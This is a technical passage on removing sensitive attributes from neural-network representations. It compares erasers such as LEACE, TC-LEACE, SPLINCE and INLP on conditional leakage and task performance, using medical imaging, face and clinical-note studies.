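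The self-organising map does not remove the need for labels. It can show that the data has a strong ordering, but Bingham and colleagues needed people's ages to discover that the ordering followed age. Labels also cover only the data used to fit the eraser, so a word or medical device that comes into use later may pass through as a new proxy.

Researchers have tried to reduce bias without using protected-attribute labels, with modest results. *What's in a Name?* (2019) tested one such method on an occupation classifier trained on the biographies. The method lowered the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's occupations from 0.173 to 0.165. The improvement was even smaller when names and pronouns were deleted, leaving only the subtler proxies.

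The remaining option is to limit all information at once, for example by adding random noise to every vector. *Local differential privacy* formalizes this by requiring that no output be more than 2^ε times as likely for one input as for another. Stadler and colleagues prove that it limits the leakage of every attribute, including those nobody has listed, to γ = ε. But their theorem then limits utility to ε as well. With ε = 0.5, accuracy on a task with two equally common labels can be at most 71%.

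## Removing only what the task does not already reveal

When a task label and a sensitive attribute are correlated, the label reveals some information about the attribute. Erasers such as LEACE remove that information too, which hurts performance on the task, yet the attribute can still be predictable from the vectors among people who share a task label. In November 2026, He and colleagues proposed an eraser that removes only the information about the attribute that the task label does not already reveal.

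### Comparing people with the same task label

*Conditional leakage* is what a representation reveals about the sensitive attribute among people who share a task label. For example, if a hospital shares X-ray vectors for diagnosing collapsed lungs, and the sensitive attribute is whether a patient has a chest tube, the conditional leakage is what the vectors reveal about chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

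He and colleagues measure it with the *conditional AUROC*. Like the ordinary AUROC, it compares people who have the trait with people who don't, but it counts only pairs with the same task label:

conditional AUROC = (n₀ AUROC₀ + n₁ AUROC₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

AUROC₀ and AUROC₁ are the attacker's results among people with W = 0 and W = 1, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of pairs in those task groups. The attacker also receives the true task label, so the result measures what the vectors add to the label. Ranking people by the label alone gives exactly 0.5, because everyone in a task group has the same label and every comparison is a tie.

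An ordinary audit can miss conditional leakage completely. Suppose that W and Z are independent, that each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the treated vector is the single number

R = W XOR Z

which is 0 when W and Z are equal and 1 when they differ. Whatever a person's Z, R is 1 half the time, so R alone reveals nothing about Z. But anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly. If W = 1 and R = 1, for instance, then Z must be 0. The ordinary AUROC is 0.5 and the conditional AUROC is 1.

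### Two parts of the linear signal

LEACE removes the covariance between the vector x and the attribute. The law of total covariance splits this into a part within the task groups and a part carried by the task:

Cov(x, Z) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

- q is the share of people with W = 1.
- c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between x and Z among people with W = 0 and W = 1.
- ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of people with the sensitive trait in those task groups.
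- μ₀ and μ₁ are the task groups' mean vectors.

The last term can be large even if the vector reveals nothing about the trait within either task group. In the earlier health care example, 80% of women and 30% of men work in health care. Suppose there are as many women as men, and the vector has one coordinate, which averages 1 for health care workers and 0 for everyone else, whatever their gender. Both c₀ and c₁ are then zero, but women average 0.8 and men 0.3, only because more women work in health care. LEACE would remove this difference by giving everyone the same value, which would also remove the whole task signal.

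A vector with more content can keep some task signal only if a gender difference within the job groups offsets the gender difference between them. The table shows the average scores before and after subtracting 0.5 from every woman's score.

| | Women in health care | Other women | Men in health care | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Women and men now both average 0.3, but men score 0.5 higher than women among health care workers and among everyone else.

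### Why the two guarantees conflict

This problem does not depend on the example. If the treated vector R linearly guards Z in the whole population, Cov(R, Z) is zero. Writing c₀′, c₁′, μ₀′ and μ₁′ for the values after treatment, the equation becomes

(1 − q) c₀′ + q c₁′ = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁′ − μ₀′)

If the task and the attribute are correlated, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is nonzero, and if R still has a linear task signal, μ₁′ − μ₀′ is nonzero too. At least one of c₀′ and c₁′ must then be nonzero, so a linear signal about the attribute remains in at least one task group. A representation that keeps a linear task signal therefore can't linearly guard an attribute correlated with the task both overall and within the task groups.

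The change in the table hurts task performance mainly in the most common comparisons. Before it, health care workers scored 1 higher than other people. Afterwards, a woman in health care scores only 0.5 higher than a man outside it, and such pairs make up 57% of all pairs of a health care worker and someone outside health care. A man in health care scores 1.5 higher than a woman outside it, but only 6% of pairs are of this kind. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of the four groups, the AUROC for predicting who works in health care falls from 0.92 to 0.83.

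He and colleagues derive a general formula for these mixed pairs. Let Δ be the gap between the task groups in standard deviations, and let β be, as before, the share of people with the trait who have W = 1 minus the share of people without it who do. If β is positive, the AUROC for pairs that follow the correlation is

Φ( (1 − β)Δ / √2 )

and for pairs that go against it, 1 + β replaces 1 − β. As the correlation approaches its maximum, a linear classifier does no better than guess on the pairs that follow it.

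Nonlinear erasers face the same conflict. Obliviator and the autoencoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* are both designed to make the vectors independent of the attribute in the whole population. Suppose they succeeded on the health care data and the vectors also revealed nothing about gender within either job group. The women's vectors would then be a mixture of 80% health care vectors and 20% others, and the men's a mixture of 30% and 70%. Independence requires these mixtures to match, which happens only if the two kinds of vector have the same distribution and so reveal nothing about who works in health care. Vectors that are useful for the task and independent of gender overall must therefore reveal gender within at least one job group.

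### When the probe uses task features

Methods that use a classifier to find the attribute can also harm the task because the classifier may rely on task features. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this can happen even when the classifier could classify everyone correctly without those features. Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

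Suppose that each vector has one coordinate for profession and one for gender. The women's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the men's are (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The gender coordinate alone separates the women from the men, with the nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Adding the two coordinates also separates them, and increases that distance to 1.41. The max-margin probe therefore gives profession as much weight as gender.

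If INLP removes the probe's direction, the first coordinate becomes half the difference between profession and gender. A woman and a man who both had a profession value of 1 now have values of 0 and 2. A classifier that used only the profession coordinate previously ignored gender but now depends on it.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that had no reason to use the unwanted concept, because all the examples used to train each one had the same value of the concept. After training, they froze each classifier and applied INLP to its vectors. A method that removed only the concept would have left the classifiers' predictions unchanged. In one data set, the task was to tell whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever the concept was correlated with the task label in the data used to fit INLP, repeated rounds eventually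 reduced the classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. The researchers tested this on artificial sentences, where they could change the concept directly and see how the classifier's prediction changed. In one setting, when task accuracy began to drop, changing the concept moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP. Adversarial training also made a classifier that had ignored the concept start using it.

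INLP's lead author, Ravfogel, agreed in an online comment that such cases can be constructed but maintained that the methods work in practice. The two positions may be compatible. In the INLP paper's test on biographies, task accuracy fell only modestly, but each round used people from a single profession, so the probe could not use profession to predict gender.

### Preserving the task's covariance

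Another possible remedy is to require the eraser to protect the task signal. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with a method called SPLINCE. It looks for the matrix P that changes the vectors least while meeting two conditions:

P Cov(x, Z) = 0

P Cov(x, W) = Cov(x, W)

LEACE meets the first condition, and the second leaves the covariance with the task unchanged. Both can hold if no direction that covaries with the task also covaries with the attribute.

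Suppose a vector has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. Only the first covaries with gender, but both covary equally with the task. LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), which loses half of the covariance with the task. SPLINCE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂), which keeps all of that covariance by replacing the first coordinate with a copy of the second.

The copy contains no new information, so a classifier trained from scratch can do equally well with either vector. Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds for any two projections that remove the same directions, provided a linear classifier is then retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice of projection can matter if the classifier stays fixed or is trained with regularisation. In a test on biographies with a regularised classifier, SPLINCE preserved more accuracy than LEACE when gender and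 profession were strongly correlated.

SPLINCE was also applied to the last layer of language models, where retraining is usually too expensive. The aim was to stop the models from using stereotypes about professions when choosing between "he" and "she", while keeping factual information, such as that a waitress is a woman. In the untreated Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59, and a one-unit increase in its factual score multiplied them by 15.71. LEACE changed these factors to 0.85 and 12.14, and SPLINCE changed them to 0.79 and 24.27. SPLINCE therefore made the model rely more on factual gender than it originally had, which shows that preserving a covariance does not ensure that a model behaves as before if it is not retrained.

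SPLINCE cannot resolve the conflict between the two guarantees. It preserves the representation's covariance with the task, so the difference between the task groups' means, μ₁′ − μ₀′, stays nonzero. It also sets the overall covariance with the attribute to zero, so if the attribute is correlated with the task, a linear signal about it must remain within at least one task group.

### Task-Conditional LEACE

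Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the eraser that He and colleagues propose, gives up the overall guarantee. It sets c₀ and c₁ to zero and leaves the part of the covariance carried by the task. The formula is almost the same as for LEACE:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P_C Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ)

The mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ again describe everybody's vectors. TC-LEACE differs from LEACE in P_C, which projects onto the whitened directions of both c₀ and c₁ instead of the single direction of Cov(x, Z). It therefore removes up to two directions. Of all affine transformations that set both covariances to zero, TC-LEACE changes the vectors least.

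In the health care example with a single coordinate, TC-LEACE would change nothing. Women would still average 0.8 and men 0.3, so anyone could still use the scores to guess gender, but only as well as their information about people's jobs allows. In general, the treated vectors satisfy

Cov(R, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(R, W)

so the remaining linear association with the attribute is proportional to the task signal. Nonlinear patterns within the task groups can also remain.

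Fitting TC-LEACE requires data from people whose W and Z are both known, with enough examples of all four combinations. Once fitted, it applies the same transformation to everyone and needs no labels. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a separate version of LEACE for each task class and refits these versions while the model trains. The vectors are sent over a communication channel, and the receiver must predict the task label from the unprotected vector to choose which version to apply.

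He and colleagues analyse only tasks and attributes with two values. With more task classes, the method would have to remove more directions and estimate them from fewer people in each class.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The main test uses the chest X-rays described earlier, in which 88% of patients with a chest tube also have a collapsed lung. A hospital wants to share vectors for diagnosing collapsed lungs without revealing who has had a tube. The attacker could be another hospital that receives the vectors and knows which of its own patients had tubes.

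He and colleagues computed the vectors with RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network as attackers and used whichever did better on validation data. The table gives AUROCs on new patients.

| Prediction | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
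| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The vectors treated with LEACE pass two standard audits but still reveal sensitive information that the diagnosis does not. One audit tests a linear probe on the data used to fit the eraser, where LEACE guarantees an AUROC of 0.5. The other compares an attack on the vectors with prediction from the diagnosis alone. The attack reached an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis (the imputation ceiling). But it still reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis can't help tell them apart.

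Although a score above the ceiling would have proved conditional leakage, a lower score does not rule it out. About 80% of the pairs in the audit of all patients compare people with different diagnoses. LEACE makes the diagnosis harder to read, so the attacker does worse on those pairs and its overall score falls. This audit also makes TC-LEACE look leakier than LEACE, though their conditional leakage is nearly the same.

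LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs by 0.176, compared with 0.042 for TC-LEACE. LEACE did the most damage for patients who had already been treated with a tube. The classifier's AUROC for telling a collapsed lung with a tube from an image with neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell from 0.89 to 0.81. TC-LEACE did better than LEACE on both comparisons, so its advantage did not come only from letting the classifier use the tube as a clue.

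The choice of eraser matters much less if the recipients use neural networks. A network lost only 0.021 after LEACE and 0.015 after TC-LEACE. The vectors treated with LEACE still contained the diagnosis, but a linear classifier could no longer recover it well.

TC-LEACE is also not a strong defence. A conditional AUROC of 0.767 means the attacker correctly ranks about three in four pairs of patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues suggest restricting who can obtain the vectors and what they may do with them, or using a nonlinear eraser that targets only conditional leakage, if one becomes available. They do not offer such an eraser themselves.

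Two other image models gave similar results. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss, but its conditional AUROC was slightly higher than LEACE's, by 0.025 and 0.023.

### Too few patients with a tube but no collapsed lung

Only 170 of the 19,237 images show a chest tube without a collapsed lung. About 100 of these were left for fitting the eraser, after some were set aside for testing and for the attackers, and the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. The small sample is probably why the linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. The increase came entirely from patients without a collapsed lung, for whom the AUROC was 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE.

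In a further test, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same vectors that the hospital would release. This avoids sampling error, but the hospital needs both labels for every patient in the release. After TC-LEACE, the linear attacker's AUROC was 0.502 for patients without a collapsed lung and 0.483 for those with one, both close to chance. After LEACE, the figures were 0.564 and 0.530, even though LEACE's overall guarantee now held exactly on the released data. Sampling error cannot explain the leakage that remains after LEACE, which supports the covariance argument. A neural network's conditional AUROC was also lower with TC-LEACE, at 0.655 compared with 0.740 with LEACE.

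The scarcity affects the measurements too. Each test set contained 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung, but comparisons involving them made up slightly more than half the weight in the conditional AUROC. The data for choosing between attackers contained between one and nine such images, too few for a conditional comparison, so the researchers had to choose by performance on all patients.

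### When removal adds information

Weber and colleagues proposed orthogonalisation for chest X-rays. When He and colleagues used it to remove the chest tube attribute, conditional leakage was worse than when they left the attribute in. They measured this leakage by training a neural network to find tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

| Image model | No removal | Orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
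| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

The table of health care scores shows how this can happen. Orthogonalisation subtracts the average difference between women and men from every woman's score, which changes the first row into the second. Women and men in the same job had the same average score before the subtraction but not after it. In the X-rays, most patients with tubes have collapsed lungs, so the average difference between patients with and without tubes includes many signs of a collapsed lung. Subtracting that difference from the vector of a patient who has a tube but no collapsed lung produces an unusual vector that a classifier can recognise.

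The earlier concern that orthogonalisation could add information about the attribute was therefore justified, at least where the task and the attribute are strongly correlated.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

A single medical example cannot show how the results depend on the strength of the correlation, so He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the trait to hide. The correlations ranged from none to β = 0.68, for smiling and high cheekbones. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and set aside the photographs of 80% of the people until the main experiment.

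Conditional leakage was still severe after LEACE, with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900 across four image models. LEACE removed less than a tenth of the conditional leakage in every model. But most of the pairs were only weakly correlated, so the results of ordinary and conditional audits differed by only about 0.003 on average.

The researchers had predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the task loss on pairs of people who differ in both the task label and the attribute, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Averaged over the 85 attribute pairs, this part of the loss was between 0.011 and 0.014 with LEACE and between 0.004 and 0.007 with TC-LEACE. After the planned correction for twelve tests, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the threshold of 0.05.

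TC-LEACE helped mainly in the most correlated third of the attribute pairs, where it avoided about two thirds of this loss, or 0.02. It made almost no difference in the middle third. In the least correlated third, it did worse than LEACE by less than 0.001, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Conditional leakage was slightly lower with TC-LEACE throughout.

When the correlation is weak, task performance is therefore little reason to prefer TC-LEACE. A developer can check this before erasing anything. The formula for mixed pairs predicted this part of LEACE's loss from the untreated vectors alone, with an average error of about 0.003. The formula does not work for neural networks or for TC-LEACE, whose losses it greatly overestimates.

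### Other erasers within task classes

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured conditional leakage for a wider range of erasers. They selected settings in which a linear attacker had less than 55% balanced accuracy across all people. They then trained a separate linear attacker for each task class and used each person's true task label to choose which attacker to apply. The table shows the attackers' balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

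| Task, attribute | No removal | INLP | LEACE | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background | 92.9 | 80.3 | 86.2 | 81.6 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Mention of another user, dialect | 80.9 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Toxic comment, mention of gender or sexuality | 75.9 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 62.1 |

The clearest example of the problem is the biographies of surgeons and nurses, where gender and profession are strongly correlated because most of the nurses are women and most of the surgeons are men. After LEACE, a linear attacker could hardly predict gender without knowing the person's profession, but it was right 97.5% of the time when given the profession.

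Pont and Garth also trained a small neural network to separate the task from the attribute in the vectors before erasure, so that removing the attribute with LEACE would do less damage to the task. On the bird photographs, where most training images show land birds on land and water birds on water, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 13.7% to 74.5%. The conditional attacker's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 80.4% on the photographs but stayed at about 98% on the biographies.

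The separation did not protect the vectors from nonlinear attackers. Without using the task label, a neural network predicted the background with 89.3% balanced accuracy after separation and LEACE, and 87.3% after LEACE alone. It also did slightly better with the separation on the other three data sets.

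## Leakage from other layers, other vectors and other attributes

An eraser such as LEACE or TC-LEACE is applied to one kind of vector, but a model computes many vectors from the same input. A language model with 32 layers that reads 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) computes a vector for every token at every layer, which makes more than 32,000 vectors. Erasing the sensitive attribute from one vector leaves it in the others, and later layers may recompute it.

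### Two vectors from one hospital note

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares two vectors taken from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, when it is used to summarise discharge notes. A hospital might store either vector for search or monitoring, and give access to staff who may not read the note itself. One is the final layer's vector for the last token before the model starts writing. The other is the average of that layer's vectors over all tokens.

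The attackers were trained on 20,000 notes to predict the patient's race as recorded by the hospital, in five groups. They were tested on 2,500 notes from other patients, with equal numbers from each group, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With the original model, a neural network was right 23.6% of the time from the last-token vector. From the averaged vectors, attackers were right about 32% of the time.

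Averaging token vectors can strengthen a weak signal because small clues add up, which is also why deleting coordinates removes so little of a signal. Suppose each token's vector separates two groups by only 0.1 standard deviations, with independent variation between tokens. A classifier can then reach 52% accuracy from one token. The average over 1,000 tokens separates the groups by 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations, which allows 94% accuracy. Real tokens overlap in what they reveal, so the gain is smaller. Liu and colleagues suggested this accumulation as a possible explanation for their result but did not test it.

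The contrast was greater for gender, where guessing gives 50%. A linear attacker scored 76.9% on the last-token vector and 99.7% on the average. The notes in this collection have a section that states the patient's sex, which presumably makes gender easy to recover from the average.

### Treating only the last token

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove race from the last-token vector by fine-tuning the model. Their method, SurfaceLoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, a technique called LoRA. As in the adversarial training described earlier, the matrices are trained to do the task while preventing a discriminator from predicting race from the last-token vector. A setting, λ, controls how much weight the training gives to hiding race.

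Unlike an eraser, SurfaceLoRA changes how the model computes its vectors, so it requires access to the model and training data for the task. It would also require recomputing any previously stored vectors from the notes.

Because leakage rose and fell during training, Liu and colleagues used separate validation patients to choose when to stop. At that point, a linear attacker was right 20.3% of the time and a neural network 20.6%, both consistent with guessing. Summary quality was only slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. But the linear attacker was still right 31.6% to 32.3% of the time on the averaged vectors, depending on which layers the average covered.

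Even the near-chance result on the last token depends on stopping training at the right moment. When the same run continued from 1,200 to 2,000 steps, the two attackers' accuracy rose to 22.7% and 22.8%. That is close to the 23.0% and 21.9% they reached after a run of the same length with λ = 0, where nothing discouraged the model from revealing race.

Targeting the average with SurfaceLoRA did not solve the problem either. With a stronger discriminator, the lowest accuracy on validation patients was 30.8%, compared with 31.6% for the best run with λ = 0.

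The study also applied several post-hoc methods to last-token vectors. The table gives the attackers' accuracy in percent.

| Directions removed | Number | Linear attacker | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.4 | 21.6 |
| Leading principal components | 100 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Random directions | 100 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| One linear classifier's directions | 5 | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| INLP | 100 | 21.2 | 21.4 |

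Liu and colleagues conclude that post-hoc removal is insufficient, but these figures can't show whether it is. With 2,500 test notes, each percentage is uncertain by about 1.6 points, more than any difference in the table. Predictions from the untreated vectors were also so close to chance that there was little to remove. A test on the averaged vectors, where the leak was large, would have been more informative.

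The generated summaries can also leak race. An attacker given only the summaries identified race with 30.6% accuracy before SurfaceLoRA and 29.9% after. Its accuracy on summaries written by clinicians was 29.8%, so much of this signal probably comes from the medical content. Fewer than 1% of the generated summaries named a racial or ethnic group.

### How later layers can recover an attribute

A layer can make an attribute linearly readable again after a linear eraser has hidden it. In the earlier example of two groups with equal means but different spreads, LEACE leaves x unchanged. Many networks contain units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If one such unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs sum to |x|. A linear attacker can use this sum to help distinguish the groups, because it averages 0.80 in the narrower group and 2.39 in the wider one.

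Linear erasers leave some information behind, and later layers can recover it, though they can't recreate information that is completely gone. In a language model, a later layer can also copy the information from tokens the eraser wasn't applied to.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) measured this kind of recovery in BERT, with part of speech (noun, verb and so on) as the attribute. It used INLP to remove part of speech from the word vectors at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and trained new probes on their output. These probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual when the removal was at one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points less accurate when it was at a layer in the second half of the network.

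The result was different when BERT saw a blank in place of the word and had to infer it from the context. After removal at the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common class. The results probably differ because a visible word still identifies its part of speech after the direct signal is removed, much as a first name can identify a person's gender.

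### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can recompute an attribute, one remedy is to erase it again at each layer. *LEACE* calls this *concept scrubbing*. It works as follows:

1. Fit LEACE to the vectors entering the first layer, and apply it.
2. Run the treated vectors through that layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the vectors that come out, and apply it before the next layer.
4. Continue until every layer receives treated vectors.

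The order in which the erasers are fitted matters because each one changes what later layers receive. Erasers fitted separately to the unmodified model could fail to remove the attribute when they are all applied together.

The researchers tested scrubbing on seven language models, again with part of speech as the attribute. They used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and about the same number to test the models. The table shows the average prediction error for four of the models, in bits per byte of text. The last column is the error of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

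| Model | Untreated | Random directions erased | Scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part-of-speech information made the largest Pythia model worse than one that ignores context. Erasing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the damage came from erasing the directions associated with part of speech. Removing a personal attribute might do much less harm, because language models need grammar for nearly every word, but the experiment did not test this.

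Fitting the erasers took up to 500 GB of storage for intermediate vectors. Recomputing the vectors avoids this, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

These tests measured prediction error, not how well attackers could recover the attribute. Each eraser protects only the vectors it is applied to, and only against linear attackers. Scrubbing applies an eraser to the vectors that enter each layer, so an operator who stores the final layer's output would need one more eraser there.

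### When a component is switched off

A related difficulty with masking inside a network is that other components can compensate for the ones switched off. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, and measured how this changed later layers' contributions to the score of the model's preferred next word. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some attention layers contributed more, while other layers that normally lower the score lowered it less.

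A network can seem to repair the damage from a deletion even if no backup component switches on. Suppose one component adds 2 to an answer's score and a later one always subtracts half of what the first adds, for a total of 1. Deleting the first component lowers the total to 0, a loss of 1 instead of 2, so the network seems to have repaired half of the damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models that judged statements true or false. They found that 52 of 81 later components opposed an earlier signal roughly in proportion to its strength, even when nothing had been deleted.

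Other recent work suggests that a model's remaining components can also compensate for those removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examines this compensation after the removal of ten attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) from GPT-2 XL. It attributes about half of the effect to weaker suppression by certain heads and the rest to increased contributions from other components.

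All three studies measured the model's answers, so they do not show that later layers restore a sensitive attribute. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether features recover in the same way. The results still matter for choosing a mask, because a unit may have carried the attribute even if switching it off hardly changes the output, as other units may have compensated for its loss.

### Several attributes at once

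An eraser that computes its output from the vector alone can't add information about any attribute. Removing gender may therefore reduce the information about age or leave it unchanged, although a particular attacker may still predict age more accurately afterward.

When LEACE removes gender, the effect on a linear attacker predicting age depends on the angle between the two attributes' directions after whitening. If they are at right angles, a linear regression predicts age as well as before. If the cosine of the angle is 0.5, the share of the variation in age that the regression can explain falls by 0.5², or a quarter.

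Linear erasers can also be applied in sequence. Once the covariance between the representation and gender is zero, no later linear transformation can make it nonzero, so LEACE for age does not undo LEACE for gender. A later nonlinear eraser can undo the gender erasure, for the same reason that a later layer can.

Hiding each attribute separately does not necessarily hide their combination. Suppose four groups are equally common, and a vector's only coordinate averages 1 for young women and older men and −1 for older women and young men. The coordinate then averages 0 for women, for men, for young people and for older people, so LEACE would remove nothing for either attribute. But the coordinate still helps distinguish young women from young men.

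In *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022) found such a gap in tweets labelled with the author's age group and gender. They fine-tuned BERT in several ways and measured how far an attacker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeded the score from always guessing the most common group.

| Training | Age | Gender | Age and gender combined |
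|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.9 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Adversarial training | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
| FaRM, attributes treated separately | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

After adversarial training, an audit that tested age and gender separately would have missed most of the leakage about their combination. FaRM hid the combination almost completely even though it treated the attributes separately, so such leakage is not inevitable. Both methods changed the model during training, and the attackers were all of one kind, so the results could differ for post-hoc erasers.

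Protecting every combination of attributes can soon use up the available dimensions. With m yes-or-no attributes, LEACE needs to remove at most m directions to protect each one separately, but up to 2^m − 1 to protect all their combinations. For ten attributes, that upper limit is 1,023 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of a BERT vector.

In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) extended INLP to four attributes of tweet authors. Those attributes and their combinations define 80 overlapping groups. Removing a direction for each group made hate-speech detection much worse after four rounds, so they removed only the main direction in each round.

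They measured fairness instead of leakage, using the largest gap between any group's true positive rate and the overall rate. This gap was 0.338 before treatment. When they allowed detection performance to fall by up to 10%, treating the attributes separately reduced the gap to 0.242, and treating all 80 groups reduced it to 0.199. With a 5% limit, treating all 80 groups increased the gap to 0.453. Small groups contain few examples, which makes their error rates hard to estimate and the best settings hard to choose.

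### New populations

An eraser fitted at one hospital may not work at another. A linear eraser guards an attribute only if it makes the group means equal. If it multiplies vectors by the matrix P, and the group means in the new population are m₁′ and m₀′, then the difference after erasure is

P(m₁′ − m₀′)

This is zero only if P removes the new difference as well as the old one. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variance 1 within each group. At the first hospital, the group means differ by 1 on the first coordinate only, so LEACE removes that coordinate. At the second hospital, the means also differ by 0.6 on the second coordinate. The eraser leaves that difference in place, so a linear attacker can guess the group correctly about 62% of the time if the groups are equally large and the values are normally distributed.

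The average difference between patients with and without chest tubes can vary between hospitals even if patients with the same diagnosis and tube status look the same at both. If tubes are more closely tied to collapsed lungs at one hospital, the difference there includes more signs of the disease, and LEACE's overall guarantee fails. TC-LEACE's guarantee within each diagnosis would still hold, because the direction between the means for patients with and without tubes in each diagnosis does not depend on how common each group is.

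In face recognition tests by Öztürk and colleagues, leakage sometimes rose sharply when attackers trained on people from the new collection of photographs. An audit therefore needs labelled data from the population on which the eraser will be used. It is unclear from these tests how much of the leakage came from a poor fit.

Liu and colleagues also tested SurfaceLoRA on a second set of clinical notes from the same hospital, but they retrained it on those notes. The experiment shows that the training method can work with differently prepared inputs, but not whether a model already treated with SurfaceLoRA would hide race at another hospital.

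## Whether removal changes what a model decides or says

An attacker's score measures how much a vector reveals about an attribute, but not whether the model relies on that attribute when it diagnoses a patient, ranks an applicant or completes a sentence. Erasing an attribute can leave every decision unchanged, and decisions can become fairer even when an attacker can still easily recover the attribute.

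### Decodable and used

An attribute is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the representation. A model *uses* the attribute if changing it alone would change the output.

An attribute can be decodable without being used. For example, the scoring formula of the employer described earlier puts no weight on gender. Erasing gender from the vectors it scores could prevent a probe from detecting gender without changing any of the scores.

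A model's decisions can also depend on gender when its representation doesn't reveal it. Suppose a hospital prefers women as nurses and men as surgeons. Its model represents each applicant by one number, which is 1 if their gender fits this preference and 0 if it doesn't, and the hospital interviews everyone with a 1. If half of the women and half of the men apply for each job, half of each group gets a 1, so nobody can infer gender from the number alone. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different. Because the hospital interviews equal shares of women and men overall, only a comparison within each job would expose the discrimination.

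Such complete concealment is probably rare. More often, a model uses an attribute in a form that the auditor's probe can't detect. In the earlier example of two groups with equal means but different spreads, logistic regression predicts group membership no better than chance, but a simple threshold results in invitations for 30% of one group and 6% of the other.

### Gaps in true positive rates

For a classifier, one common measure of fairness is the gap in true positive rates. The true positive rate for nurses is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. For a profession y, with W as the true profession and Ŵ as the predicted one, the gap is

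gap(y) = P(Ŵ = y | woman, W = y) − P(Ŵ = y | man, W = y)

To get one figure for all N professions, researchers usually take the root mean square:

overall gap = √( (1/N) Σ gap(y)² )

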